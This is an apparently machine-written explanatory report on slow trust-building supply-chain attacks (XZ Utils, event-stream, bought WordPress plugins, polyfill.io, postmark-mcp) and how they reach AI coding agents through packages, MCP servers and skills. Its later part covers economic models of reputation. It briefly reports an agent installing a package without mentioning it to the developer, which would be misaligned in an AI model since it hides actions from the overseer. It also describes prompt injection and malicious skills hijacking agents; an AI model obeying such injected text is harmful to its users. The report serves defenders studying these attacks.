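# Slow trust-building attacks on the software and tools that AI agents choose

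## How AI agents come to trust software

AI coding agents are programs that carry out tasks described in ordinary language by writing code, running commands and testing the result. Like human programmers, they build much of their software from components that strangers have published. An agent can choose among these components using public facts, such as how many people download one, how long it has existed and who maintains it. Such a fact is a reputation signal when someone treats it as evidence of trustworthiness. In a long con, an attacker exploits these signals by doing honest or harmless work for months or years to win trust, then using that trust in one harmful release.

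### From a request to an installed package

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web application reuse its database connections instead of opening a new one for every visitor. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and executes the commands it writes. The agent first decides whether to use someone else's code or write its own. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a benchmark covering 20 kinds of request, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of its picks, about twice the share of a model two generations older.

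When an agent decides to reuse existing software, it looks for a package (software published for others to install) in a registry, a public catalogue such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A project's maintainers are the people or accounts with the right to change it or publish its releases. Agents often choose packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by agents and counted 53,277 changes to the packages those projects rely on. Additions made up 45% of these changes and version updates 25.5%.

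The search returns two candidates. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes each registry entry as a mix of structured fields, which the registry records, and free text, which the publisher writes. In a pair constructed for the paper, one package has 4.2 million weekly downloads and a release from August 2026, while the other has 61,000 downloads and a last release in June 2025. Both publishers promise the same connection pooling. On the structured fields alone, the first package is the better choice, so suppose the agent installs it.

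Installing a package takes one command. A package manager fetches the package and its direct and indirect dependencies, and records the chosen package in a file called the manifest. A command without a version number, such as `npm install react`, fetches the latest release (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026, *YUL*). An agent may install a package without telling the developer. In an example from *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026), an agent adding a login system runs `pip3 install passlib` but doesn't mention it in its reply, so the developer would find out only by reading the changed files.

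Permission prompts offer limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of that coding agent approve 97% of them. Anthropic also showed each of 1,053 paid testers one planted, clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, having made the automated check the default on several plans. The check is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and installing a well-regarded package doesn't obviously look like any of those to a classifier or a person.

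### What the software can reach

A package can run code when it is installed and when an application uses it. npm used to run a package's installation scripts automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop doing so unless a project explicitly allows it, and the new version came out in July 2026. The change does not affect code that runs once an application loads the package. That code has the same permissions as the application, which on a developer's own computer commonly include access to the developer's files, stored credentials and network connection. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a hostile package, torchtriton, that took data from people who ran a standard install. The data included environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, and SSH keys, which log a user in to other machines.

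Next the developer wants the agent to query the database directly, and adds an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) explains that a model choosing among such tools sees the server's name, the tool's name, a description and the input fields. It does not see the code behind them. A server on the user's machine runs with the same privileges as the program that connects to it, and the protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises developers to warn users of this. Connecting an account gives the server more access. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes users who gave GitHub's MCP server blanket permission to act for them, which could let its tools read and write in private code repositories as well as public ones.

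The agent may also load a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what it can do. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) explains that agents follow skills with their user's permissions, so a skill can run shell commands, use the network and modify files. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. It found that a malicious skill can also act through the accounts the agent is logged in to. A skill written entirely in prose can therefore do as much damage as a program, because the agent carries out its instructions.

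A user's exposure is what an attacker could take or damage if trusted software became malicious. It depends on the software's permissions, and the reputation that got the software installed doesn't reduce it.

### The update nobody reads

Three months later the developer asks for a bug fix, and while fixing it the agent also updates the pooling package to the newest version. The tests pass, the developer merges the change, and nobody reads the differences between the package's two versions.

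This is normal and mostly sensible, since old versions carry known flaws. Sharma and colleagues think it doesn't happen enough. Their tool, YUL, stops an agent from declaring a version that excludes the latest release. But a rule that always delivers the latest release will deliver it even when it contains an attack. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, often because the model recalled a version from its training data. This habit gives some accidental protection, because an exact old version number cannot pull in an attack published last week. However, 30 of the 42 outdated declarations by Opus were floating tags rather than exact numbers, such as `v4` in GitHub Actions, a service that automates builds. A project's maintainers can change what a floating tag points to.

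MCP servers and skills change in other ways. The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or data access without asking again. Skills mostly stay the same once developers copy them from one repository to another. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. Security fixes rarely reach the copies, and presumably malicious edits would rarely reach them either. Skills that fetch material from their publisher each time they run are the exception. Unit 42 describes one on ClawHub, money-radar, that loaded its list of recommended financial products from an outside website, so the publisher could change the agent's advice without releasing a new version.

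### The three stages of a long con

An attacker with patience can use every step of this episode.

1. **Building trust.** The attacker publishes useful software, or contributes sound fixes to somebody else's. The work may be entirely genuine, and a scanner that passes it makes no mistake.
2. **Gaining reach or publishing rights.** Someone who owns a package can already publish and needs users, as with postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email. Someone inside another person's project has the users and needs the rights, as in XZ Utils, a compression library whose attacker, according to Help Net Security's *New open-source project takeover attacks spotted, stymied*, spent a long time persuading its main maintainer to share the work.
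3. **The attack release.** This is the first published version that contains the harmful code or instruction. It reaches users through the same channel as every harmless version before it.

Other attacks on the same machines can be quick. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can use the reputation the maintainer has already earned. JFrog's *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* describes malware that collected npm login tokens and tried to spread by compromising further packages. A look-alike package relies on a person mistyping a name or an agent misremembering it. Agents also sometimes make up package names, and Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

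Hidden instructions, or prompt injection, are text that a model obeys even though it arrived as data. An attacker can aim such text at a famous project without having built anything there. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of GitHub, found that six of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist have more than 10,000 stars. Many malicious skills were also quick attacks. Within weeks of OpenClaw's release, about 17% of the skills analysed carried malicious payloads, according to a Bitdefender Labs count cited by Unit 42, so the attackers had little time to earn trust.

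Checking names stops look-alikes, stronger logins hinder account thieves, and filters catch some hidden instructions. In a slow trust-building attack, however, the name is correct, the account belongs to the person using it, and there is nothing to filter until the malicious release. To the user, a stolen account and a betrayal by its owner look much the same, because in both cases a package with a good history becomes malicious from one version to the next. Users who check only the publisher's past may miss both attacks, but checking the new release can catch either.

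### Good software and good intentions

People use reputation signals to judge whether software is good and whether its publisher intends harm, and it is easy to confuse the two questions.

Two years of working releases and prompt bug fixes are strong evidence that software is well made, because a careless maintainer is unlikely to produce that record by luck. They are much weaker evidence that the maintainer has good intentions, because a patient attacker tries to build the same record, and a competent one does so by publishing good software until the attack.

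A track record is weaker evidence of intent, but it is still useful. Requiring some history would have excluded skills that were hostile from their first upload, and it makes attackers spend time building a record. The harder a record is to imitate, the better evidence of intent it is, but an impressive record can be easy to imitate. Even a correct judgment of intent can become outdated, because a well-meaning maintainer may hand the project to someone else.

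Public records can show whether software has known flaws, but not what its maintainers intend. Singla and colleagues compared the versions that agents and humans chose with published security advisories. Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for humans, though the two groups may have been doing different tasks. A patched version was available in 86.58% of the agents' cases. Louck and colleagues point out that a registry can't confirm a claim that maintainers have frozen a package, because no registry records what they intend. Scanning the contents doesn't reveal intent either, because a backup tool needs to read every file, just as a program that steals data does. Seddik flagged skills that bundle executable files or instruct risky actions, and cautions that the flags mark capability rather than malice.

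### When the consumer is a program

Human developers also install code they haven't read, and Anthropic's 13.6% figure is a reason not to assume that an engineer would be vigilant in an agent's place. Still, some things change when an agent chooses the software. These differences are reasons to examine agents more closely, but they don't by themselves prove that agents are easier to fool.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* uses the term "install gap" for the lack of any check on a package's authenticity, name or version between its mention in documentation and the moment its code runs. A person following the same documentation has a chance to hesitate, but an agent can go from search to running code within one session, before scheduled dependency scans have checked the change.

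Many copies of one model may also make the same choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes technological monoculture, in which many parties depend on one component that can fail for all of them, from algorithmic monoculture, in which many parties use one decision rule and so make correlated errors. A popular coding agent could produce both by applying one rule that selects the same component in thousands of projects. An attacker whose package became the default would then reach all those projects after building trust only once. Amplifying found that some choices never varied, with Fable picking GitHub Actions in 55 of 55 cases and the payment service Stripe in 21 of 21.

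That evidence deserves less weight because Amplifying sells private benchmarks to software vendors and used only four starter projects. Some of the unanimous winners are large companies' services, which an outsider could hardly take over by slowly building trust, and in eight of the 20 categories no answer reached half of the responses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) points the other way, finding 3,988 distinct external packages across 7,888 pull requests. Perhaps agents converge on the same tools when they start from a nearly empty project and choose more varied ones when existing code constrains them.

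Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which is close to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but only while it is on. Software that an agent installs and runs with such broad permissions can inherit far more access than the task requires.

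Finally, an agent has little access to the doubts that people form about each other. In April 2024 two open-source foundations published an alert, Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (2024), after a council at one of them received a suspicious series of emails. The warning signs they listed, as ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount* reports, include someone who pursues a maintainer in a friendly but aggressive and persistent way. A maintainer notices this in private messages and perhaps mentions it to a colleague, but it appears in no structured field. An agent could read public discussions if told to, possibly more thoroughly than an engineer would, but an agent comparing two registry entries for a routine task may have only those entries to go on.

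## Study the cases in which trust came first

Until the malicious release, a registry entry describes an honest project, often accurately. Five attacks between 2018 and 2026 left enough of a public record to reconstruct what a careful user would have seen shortly before each one. The maintainers of XZ Utils and event-stream each accepted help from a stranger. Buyers acquired the Essential Plugin portfolio and polyfill.io. The publisher of postmark-mcp created a new package and spent far less time building trust than most reports of the attack suggest.

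### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

Lasse Collin and others designed the file format of the XZ Utils compression library between 2005 and 2008, and Linux developers came to use it widely, including for kernel images. By 2021 Collin was maintaining the project alone and unpaid, and development had nearly stopped.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small settings file for text editors. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that Jia Tan sent a fix for a build problem a month later, then more patches that look fine even in hindsight. Collin first merged Jia Tan's code in February 2022.

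The pressure began that April, when a person signing as Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May someone signing as Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, wrote that he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping privately and might take a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that people should remember "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

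Nobody has proved that Kumar and Ens worked with Jia Tan, and the evidence that they did is circumstantial. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data, and never returned to the list. One person with a new address would mean little, but several who all push for the same change and then vanish are hard to explain innocently. Their messages didn't improve Jia Tan's public statistics, but they put pressure on Collin, the only person who could grant the rights.

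Jia Tan gained those rights in small steps. Collin added the account to the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and had bug reports sent to both of them from November. By the end of December Jia Tan could change the code directly, and on 18 March 2023 Jia Tan built and published version 5.4.2. Jia Tan could therefore already publish releases eleven months before the attack release, and spent the remaining time on preparation and more ordinary maintenance.

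Part of the preparation may have been done under another name. In June 2023, "Hans Jansen" contributed a feature that lets the library choose between versions of a function when a program starts, for a small gain in speed. The backdoor later relied on that feature. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a software-engineering study of the attack, leaves open whether the contribution was a genuine improvement. But Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

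#### Eight malicious commits

Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project) and classified 91,263 lines by type. Jia Tan's main contribution was documentation and translation. The translations covered so many languages that the researchers suspect Jia Tan used automatic tools or copied from other projects. Such work is easy to produce and draws little scrutiny, yet it keeps a name visible in the project's history. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and took over announcements and support questions.

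After the attack, Collin reviewed almost three years of contributions and confirmed eight commits as malicious, all from 2024. A reviewer who had audited every line Jia Tan wrote in 2022 and 2023 would therefore have found no confirmed malicious code. The count may be incomplete, since Collin also removed the function-choosing feature, officially to simplify maintenance. Even so, the finding counts against any check that samples a contributor's past work.

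Przymus and Durieux mention warning signs such as a rapid change in expertise and an unusual investment of time, but they think these signs often can't be told apart from the habits of a keen and skilled volunteer.

By early 2024 XZ Utils looked healthier than it had for years. Commits and messages had increased. In the second half of 2023, 24 developers took part, 19 of whom had created their accounts before 2021 and had credible histories. Most were presumably real people, attracted by Jia Tan's move of the project to GitHub. A user who scored projects on activity, number of maintainers and speed of response would have scored XZ Utils higher because of the attacker's work, and each measurement would have been correct.

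#### The repository and the archive

Reviewers normally read a project's source repository, which holds the code and its history. Linux distributions often build instead from a release archive that a maintainer assembles and uploads. The archive usually contains build scripts that the repository lacks, because packaging tools generate or add them. The XZ attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the archive.

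On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the harmful code to the repository, disguised as test files, though Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January. Testing a compression library requires odd and damaged files, and a notice in the test directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of them had no readable source. On 24 February Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its archive contained a modified version of `build-to-host.m4`, a standard build script in many projects. The modified script extracted the hidden code and put it into the library when someone built a Debian or Red Hat package.

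A reviewer who read only the repository would have seen opaque test files but no instruction to use them. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed an extra script, but one of a normal kind. To catch the attack by inspection, the reviewer had to compare that script with the standard copy, or build the package and examine the result.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH doesn't itself use XZ Utils, but several distributions modify it to report to systemd, which manages a Linux system's services, and systemd's library loaded the XZ Utils library. This let the backdoor replace the function that checks a login signature, so anyone with a particular private key could run commands without logging in. A server's owner could be exposed without having chosen XZ Utils.

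#### A hurried ending

The attacker had been patient for a long time but rushed in the last month. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading the XZ library, which would apparently have defeated the attack, and the change went in on 5 March. The idea had come up publicly in late January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this made the attacker hurry. On 4 March a memory-checking tool began to report errors at the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan published a misleading fix, quietly replaced the hidden files and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jia Tan also wrote to Fedora and Ubuntu to get the new version accepted.

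Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor. According to Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Freund noticed that the login service on his Debian machine was using more processor time than usual to reject the constant password-guessing attempts from the internet. He traced the excess to the XZ library, warned the distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

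When Freund found the backdoor, version 5.6.0 had been out for 33 days. The backdoor had reached Debian's testing branch and the beta of Fedora 40, but Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. They say the operation lasted 2.6 years, although the first and last dates they give are about 2.4 years apart. Freund noticed a side effect that a more efficient backdoor might not have had. He had not been reviewing XZ Utils or assessing its maintainers.

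### event-stream: a handover to a helpful stranger

The attacker who compromised event-stream, an npm package for processing data streams, needed about a month to get publishing rights. Other people had built the package's excellent record. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) lists more than 2,000 stars, 33 contributors, 84 releases since 2011 and 3,931 other packages that depended on it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) puts average weekly downloads at about two million. But the last regular release was two years old.

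Dominic Tarr, who wrote event-stream, had published more than 400 packages and no longer used this one. In August or early September 2018, a user called right9ctrl emailed him and offered to take it over, and Tarr gave the stranger full publishing rights. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr explains that he had written the package for fun, that maintaining a popular package brought responsibility and no pay, and that sharing publishing rights had been normal practice since npm's early days. He writes that right9ctrl "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". Critics blamed Tarr for carelessness, but it is hard to see what he should have checked, since the first contributions were harmless and the alternative was a package with no active maintainer.

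The attack itself used two packages. On 5 August someone under the name Antonio Macias had published a small, harmless one called flatmap-stream. The steps after the handover were these:

- **4 and 5 September:** right9ctrl updates event-stream's dependencies, improves its examples and releases version 3.3.5.
- **9 September:** right9ctrl makes event-stream depend on flatmap-stream and releases version 3.3.6, which still contains nothing harmful.
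- **16 September:** right9ctrl removes flatmap-stream again and releases version 4.0.0.
- **5 October:** version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream appears, and this one contains the attack.

The attack reached other projects through version ranges. Event-stream 3.3.6 depended on flatmap-stream `^0.1.0`, where the caret lets npm install later compatible versions. Many projects in turn depended on event-stream `^3.3.5`. A fresh installation therefore fetched event-stream 3.3.6 and, from 5 October, the hostile version of flatmap-stream, although nobody had changed event-stream since September. The newest version of event-stream, 4.0.0, did not include the suspicious dependency, so the package looked clean to anyone who checked that version. Projects that specified `^3.3.5` still installed the attack because the caret excluded 4.0.0.

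Few users of event-stream were harmed. The malicious code was encrypted, and its key was the description of the project running it, so it could be decrypted only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. There it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that Copay confirmed versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 of the wallet shipped with the code. A company testing event-stream in an isolated environment would have seen no harmful behavior. Arvanitis and colleagues think that conventional program analysis would probably have missed the attack too.

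The attacker had used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a deprecation warning that led to the attack's discovery. On 29 October, the developer Jayden Seric asked the maintainers of another tool, nodemon, why it was printing the warning. Three weeks later, a user called FallingSnow reported a suspected injected attack. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the hostile version came out. Snyk believes the code would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

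The package's stars, dependents and release history all dated from before the handover, so they were no evidence about right9ctrl, whose own public record with the package was a few weeks of tidying.

### Reputation for sale

The buyer of Essential Plugin, a collection of more than 30 add-ons for WordPress websites, did not even do the tidying. Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* traces the collection's history. A team in India had built the plugins since about 2015. By late 2024 their revenue had fallen by 35 to 45%, and one of them listed the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses. A buyer known only as "Kris", with a background in search-engine, cryptocurrency and gambling marketing, bought it for a six-figure sum in early 2025.

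The buyer's first change to the code was the backdoor. Version 2.6.7 of one plugin, Countdown Timer Ultimate, came out on 8 August 2025 with a note about checking compatibility with WordPress 6.8.2. It added 191 lines, some of which let a remote server choose a function and run it on the website. The code went into an analytics component that had worked properly for years. The backdoor stayed inactive until 5 April 2026, when the server began sending instructions. Infected sites then showed spam links and fake pages only to Google's crawler, so their owners saw nothing wrong.

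On 7 August 2025, the day before the attack release, the plugin was almost nine years old and belonged to a collection with 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026). But the sale had also left public traces. A new publishing account had appeared in May, the author names in the files had changed a few days later, and Flippa had published a case study about the deal in July. According to Anchor Hosting, WordPress.org neither reviewed such transfers nor told users about them, so a site owner would have had to look for these traces to learn of the sale.

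WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins on 7 April 2026, within two days of the activation, and forced an update the next day. Austin Ginder, the owner of Anchor Hosting, had learned of the problem from a client who saw a warning in the site's dashboard. He compared old backups and found that one configuration file had grown from 3,345 to 9,540 bytes on 6 April. The forced update had stopped the plugin from contacting its server but had left the spam code in that file. The published code, which anyone could read, had contained the backdoor for eight months before the activation, so a waiting period of a few weeks would not have stopped it.

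Ginder notes that a buyer made a similar purchase in 2017, paying $15,000 for Display Widgets, a plugin with 200,000 installations. The buyer filled it with payday loan ads and went on to compromise at least nine plugins in the same way.

Polyfill.io supplied missing features to old browsers. Websites loaded its code afresh from the polyfill.io address, so whoever controlled the server could change the code without anyone installing a new version. According to *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*, a record kept by the cloud software foundation CNCF, a Chinese company bought the address and the project's GitHub account in February 2024. From that month, the original author, Andrew Betts, explicitly warned users to remove polyfill.io immediately (Willison, 2024). The security company Sansec observed malware coming from the service in June. More than 100,000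 sites were still using it when the attack became known, including Intuit and the World Economic Forum, according to TechTarget.

A purchase like this is not strictly a long con, because the buyer does no honest work. The user is in the same position, though, because the good record is real but belongs to someone who has left. The event-stream case falls between a long con and a purchase, since right9ctrl did a little unpaid work and gained a reputation that someone else had built over seven years.

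### postmark-mcp: fifteen versions in two days

The case closest to AI agents is postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm for sending email through the Postmark service. According to Koi Security, the company that exposed it in September 2025, the tool worked flawlessly for fifteen versions, and developers recommended it to their teams and used it daily. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher's server. Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Postmark also wrote that the attacker had "built trust over 15 versions".

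The registry dates leave almost no time for trust to build. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded postmark-mcp on 15 September 2025 and released the hostile version on 17 September. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* also dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and reports that a rapid series of releases reached 1.0.18 two days later.

So the number of versions said little about the package's age. A publisher chooses when to issue a version and what to call it, and fifteen in two days probably reflects somebody getting a new package to work. The package was at most two days old when it reached version 1.0.15, a number that someone could have taken for a sign of maturity.

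The download figures also look smaller on closer inspection. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives 1,643 as the total. These can both be true of a package that existed for about ten days, but the weekly figure suggests a steadier following than the total does. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated from this that 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked a day. Koi more or less admits that this is a guess, and it looks high for a package that existed so briefly.

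The package's limited trust came from two other sources, a genuine Postmark project and the publisher's record. The package took its name and most of its code from the Postmark project on GitHub. Postmark had not published its own version on npm, so a search there found only the copy. The genuine project was itself obscure, with one watcher and two stars according to ReversingLabs. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects, and Snyk counted 31 other packages under the same npm account. That history might have reassured someone who looked it up, but none of these reports shows that the publisher built it to gain trust.

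The attack is therefore better described as impersonation after a very short harmless period. The package's own entry gave little reason to trust it. ReversingLabs' automated scan record, *postmark-mcp*, lists one contributor, no dependent packages and no declared source repository. The package was one day old on the day before the attack release, so a rule requiring even a week of public history would have excluded it.

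Koi says its monitoring system flagged the change in behaviour when 1.0.16 appeared. If this vendor's account of its own product is accurate, postmark-mcp is the only one of the five cases in which a check on the new release caught the attack. Koi contacted the publisher and got no reply, but the package had disappeared from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

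### The cases side by side

| Case | Time spent earning trust | Public signals just before the attack | What changed | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Almost 28 months | Established library, two maintainers, rising activity, contributors with old accounts | An altered build script in the release archive activated code hidden in test files | Andres Freund, after 33 days, from unusual processor use |
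| event-stream | About two months, with publishing rights after one | Over 2,000 stars, 3,931 dependent packages, about two million weekly downloads, a new maintainer | A small new dependency issued a hostile version | Jayden Seric reported an odd warning after 24 days; npm removed the code after 52 |
| Essential Plugin | None by the buyer, about ten years by the sellers | 400,000 installations across the collection, a new publishing account and changed author names | The buyer's first commit added a backdoor | WordPress.org closed the plugins after eight months, within two days of activation |
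| polyfill.io | None by the buyer | Over 100,000 sites, and a public warning from the original author | The server began to send malicious code, with no new version | Sansec, about four months after the sale |
| postmark-mcp | Two days | About fifteen versions, one contributor, no dependent packages, no declared source | One added line copied every email to the publisher | Koi's monitoring flagged the new version; the package was gone within eight days |

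### How common long cons are

Only XZ Utils, the most frequently cited case, involved an attacker who worked for years to earn trust. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* gives a fairer idea of how common such attacks are. Its author, a professional maintainer, collected every compromise of widely used software he could find and asked how the attacker first got in. The list has 18 entries.

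Five of the 18 cases began with phishing, in which a maintainer gives login details to a fake website. Another five began with a GitHub feature that runs a project's automated jobs, with that project's privileges, when a stranger proposes a change or comments. Two more began with leaked credentials, as did possibly three others. A maintainer or owner is confirmed to have handed control to the attacker in only two cases, XZ Utils and polyfill.io, and may have done so in one more. Polyfill.io was bought, so XZ Utils is the only confirmed case of earned trust, while seven to ten cases began with stolen or leaked credentials.

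The numbers are small, and the classifications can change. In April 2026, the author moved one incident out of the handover group after learning more about it. The survey also leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, which excludes ordinary look-alikes and would probably exclude postmark-mcp.

Reports from the following months support the same conclusion. Microsoft (2026) found that in June 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a listed Mastra maintainer, which had rights to publish every package under the project's name. The attacker used the account to make those packages depend on a malicious imitation of a popular date library. Intelligence Community News' *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* describes a compromised publisher account at the machine-learning package PyTorch Lightning and hijacked packages from Red Hat Cloud Services.

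Crowdfund Insider's *Open-Source Software Malware Surging* (2026) reports research by the security company Endor Labs that found 92% of recorded npm account takeovers happened in 2025. This means that recorded takeovers rose steeply, perhaps partly because of better recording, not that takeovers make up 92% of attacks.

Sonatype (2026), which sells protection against malicious open-source packages, identified 21,764 of them in the first three months of 2026. Very few long cons are known by comparison, but a count of packages gives a throwaway look-alike the same weight as a library that Linux servers load by default. Someone deciding how much effort to spend on long cons should consider how far each attack could reach as well as how often such attacks happen.

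The known cases are also a biased sample. Freund found one attack because its code used too much processor time, and Seric found another because its code used an outdated function. Attacks without such defects may still be undetected. Any count also misses operations still in their trust-building stage, as a count made in 2023 would have missed XZ Utils. The suspicious emails that prompted two open-source foundations to issue their alert in April 2024 suggest that some attempts also fail before any malicious code exists to record.

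Account thefts also go unrecorded, but probably less often, because the rightful owner may notice a release they didn't make and complain. In a long con, the attacker owns the account, so there is no other owner to complain.

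## Work out when waiting pays the attacker

Known long cons may be so much rarer than stolen accounts partly because they take more time and work. Someone who steals an account can attack the same day, while someone running a long con must first do months of useful work, which may be wasted if another maintainer grows suspicious or the project falls out of use. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s, mostly for sellers, advisers and online traders. Some of their assumptions hold in an open registry, but others fail in ways that help the attacker.

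### Honest behaviour as an investment

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone who may be a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who gains by misleading them. Both would claim to be friends, so the person can judge reliability only by actions. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth while the stakes are low, because each accurate report makes the next one more believable. Once the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies for the gain and loses all credibility.

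Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say that in such models, trust-building typically comes before exploitation. In their own model, a spy leaves secret intelligence unused for a while so that the target, thinking the spy knows nothing, acts more openly. Jia Tan's eleven harmless months as a publisher of XZ Utils may be a similar case.

Sobel's model differs from a registry in two ways. His trusting party learns after each round whether the report was true, whereas the backdoor in the Essential Plugin collection sat in published code for eight months. The stakes in his model also don't depend on how the players behave, but in a registry good behaviour raises them, because a package that works well attracts more users and each new user adds to what an attacker could gain.

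People often advise starting small with a stranger and raising the stakes slowly. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, work out when this is the best arrangement. In their model, an informed adviser deals repeatedly with a decision-maker who may secretly have different goals, and one of the two sets how much is at stake in each round. If their goals might conflict sharply, the stakes start small and grow. A decision-maker whose goals do differ then behaves well early on to keep receiving good advice on later, bigger decisions. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

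That result doesn't carry over well to software. The adviser in the model would rather keep working with a biased partner than expose one at the start, because both gain from accurate information even when their goals differ. A company has no such reason to keep a hostile publisher. Growing stakes would keep that publisher well behaved for a time, but it would then betray the company when the company had the most to lose.

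### Future income as a hostage

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask why a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay. The firm can sell poor goods at the price of good ones, but only once, because every buyer hears about it by the next period and stops buying. It stays honest if its future profits are worth more than that one-time gain.

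Write H for the profit from one period of honest trading, K for the profit from the period in which the firm cheats, and r for the interest rate. Honest profits continue indefinitely and are worth H/r today, while the cheating profit is worth K/(1 + r). So the firm stays honest as long as

K/H < (1 + r)/r.

At a 5% interest rate, the right-hand side is 21, so a publisher whose reputation earns $1,000 a year would turn down any fraud worth less than $21,000.

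If competition drives H down to zero, the firm always cheats. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay more than the competitive price for quality they can't inspect, and they compare the extra to "protection money". Firms compete for this extra income by spending on things that lose their value if the firm cheats, such as advertising or an expensive sign, so the spending works like collateral.

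Most packages are free, so H is often close to zero. Dominic Tarr, for example, had no income from event-stream to protect. If the theory held literally, every unpaid maintainer would cheat. They rarely do, presumably because most maintainers value honesty, whereas Klein and Leffler assume managers who don't. Free software therefore depends on its maintainers' character, their jobs and their fear of prosecution, and registries record none of these. By contrast, a payment company that deliberately betrayed users of its own MCP server would destroy a business worth far more than the attack.

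The model also leaves out theft. Its dishonest firms can deliver less than they promised but can't steal from customers, so their gain depends on what customers pay. A hostile package can take whatever its permissions allow, so K may be very large even when the package is free.

A premium can't keep an attacker honest if the attacker wants no future business, because there is no later income to lose. Klein and Leffler discuss a similar case in a footnote. A firm with a known closing date will cheat in its last period. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality then, so the firm has no reason to stay honest in the period before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the arrangement fails from the start. It can survive if nobody knows the closing date for certain. In a long con, the attacker chooses the date and the users don't know there is one, so they trust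 the attacker until the attack release. Such an attacker stays honest today only because a bigger attack may be possible later.

### Cheap new names

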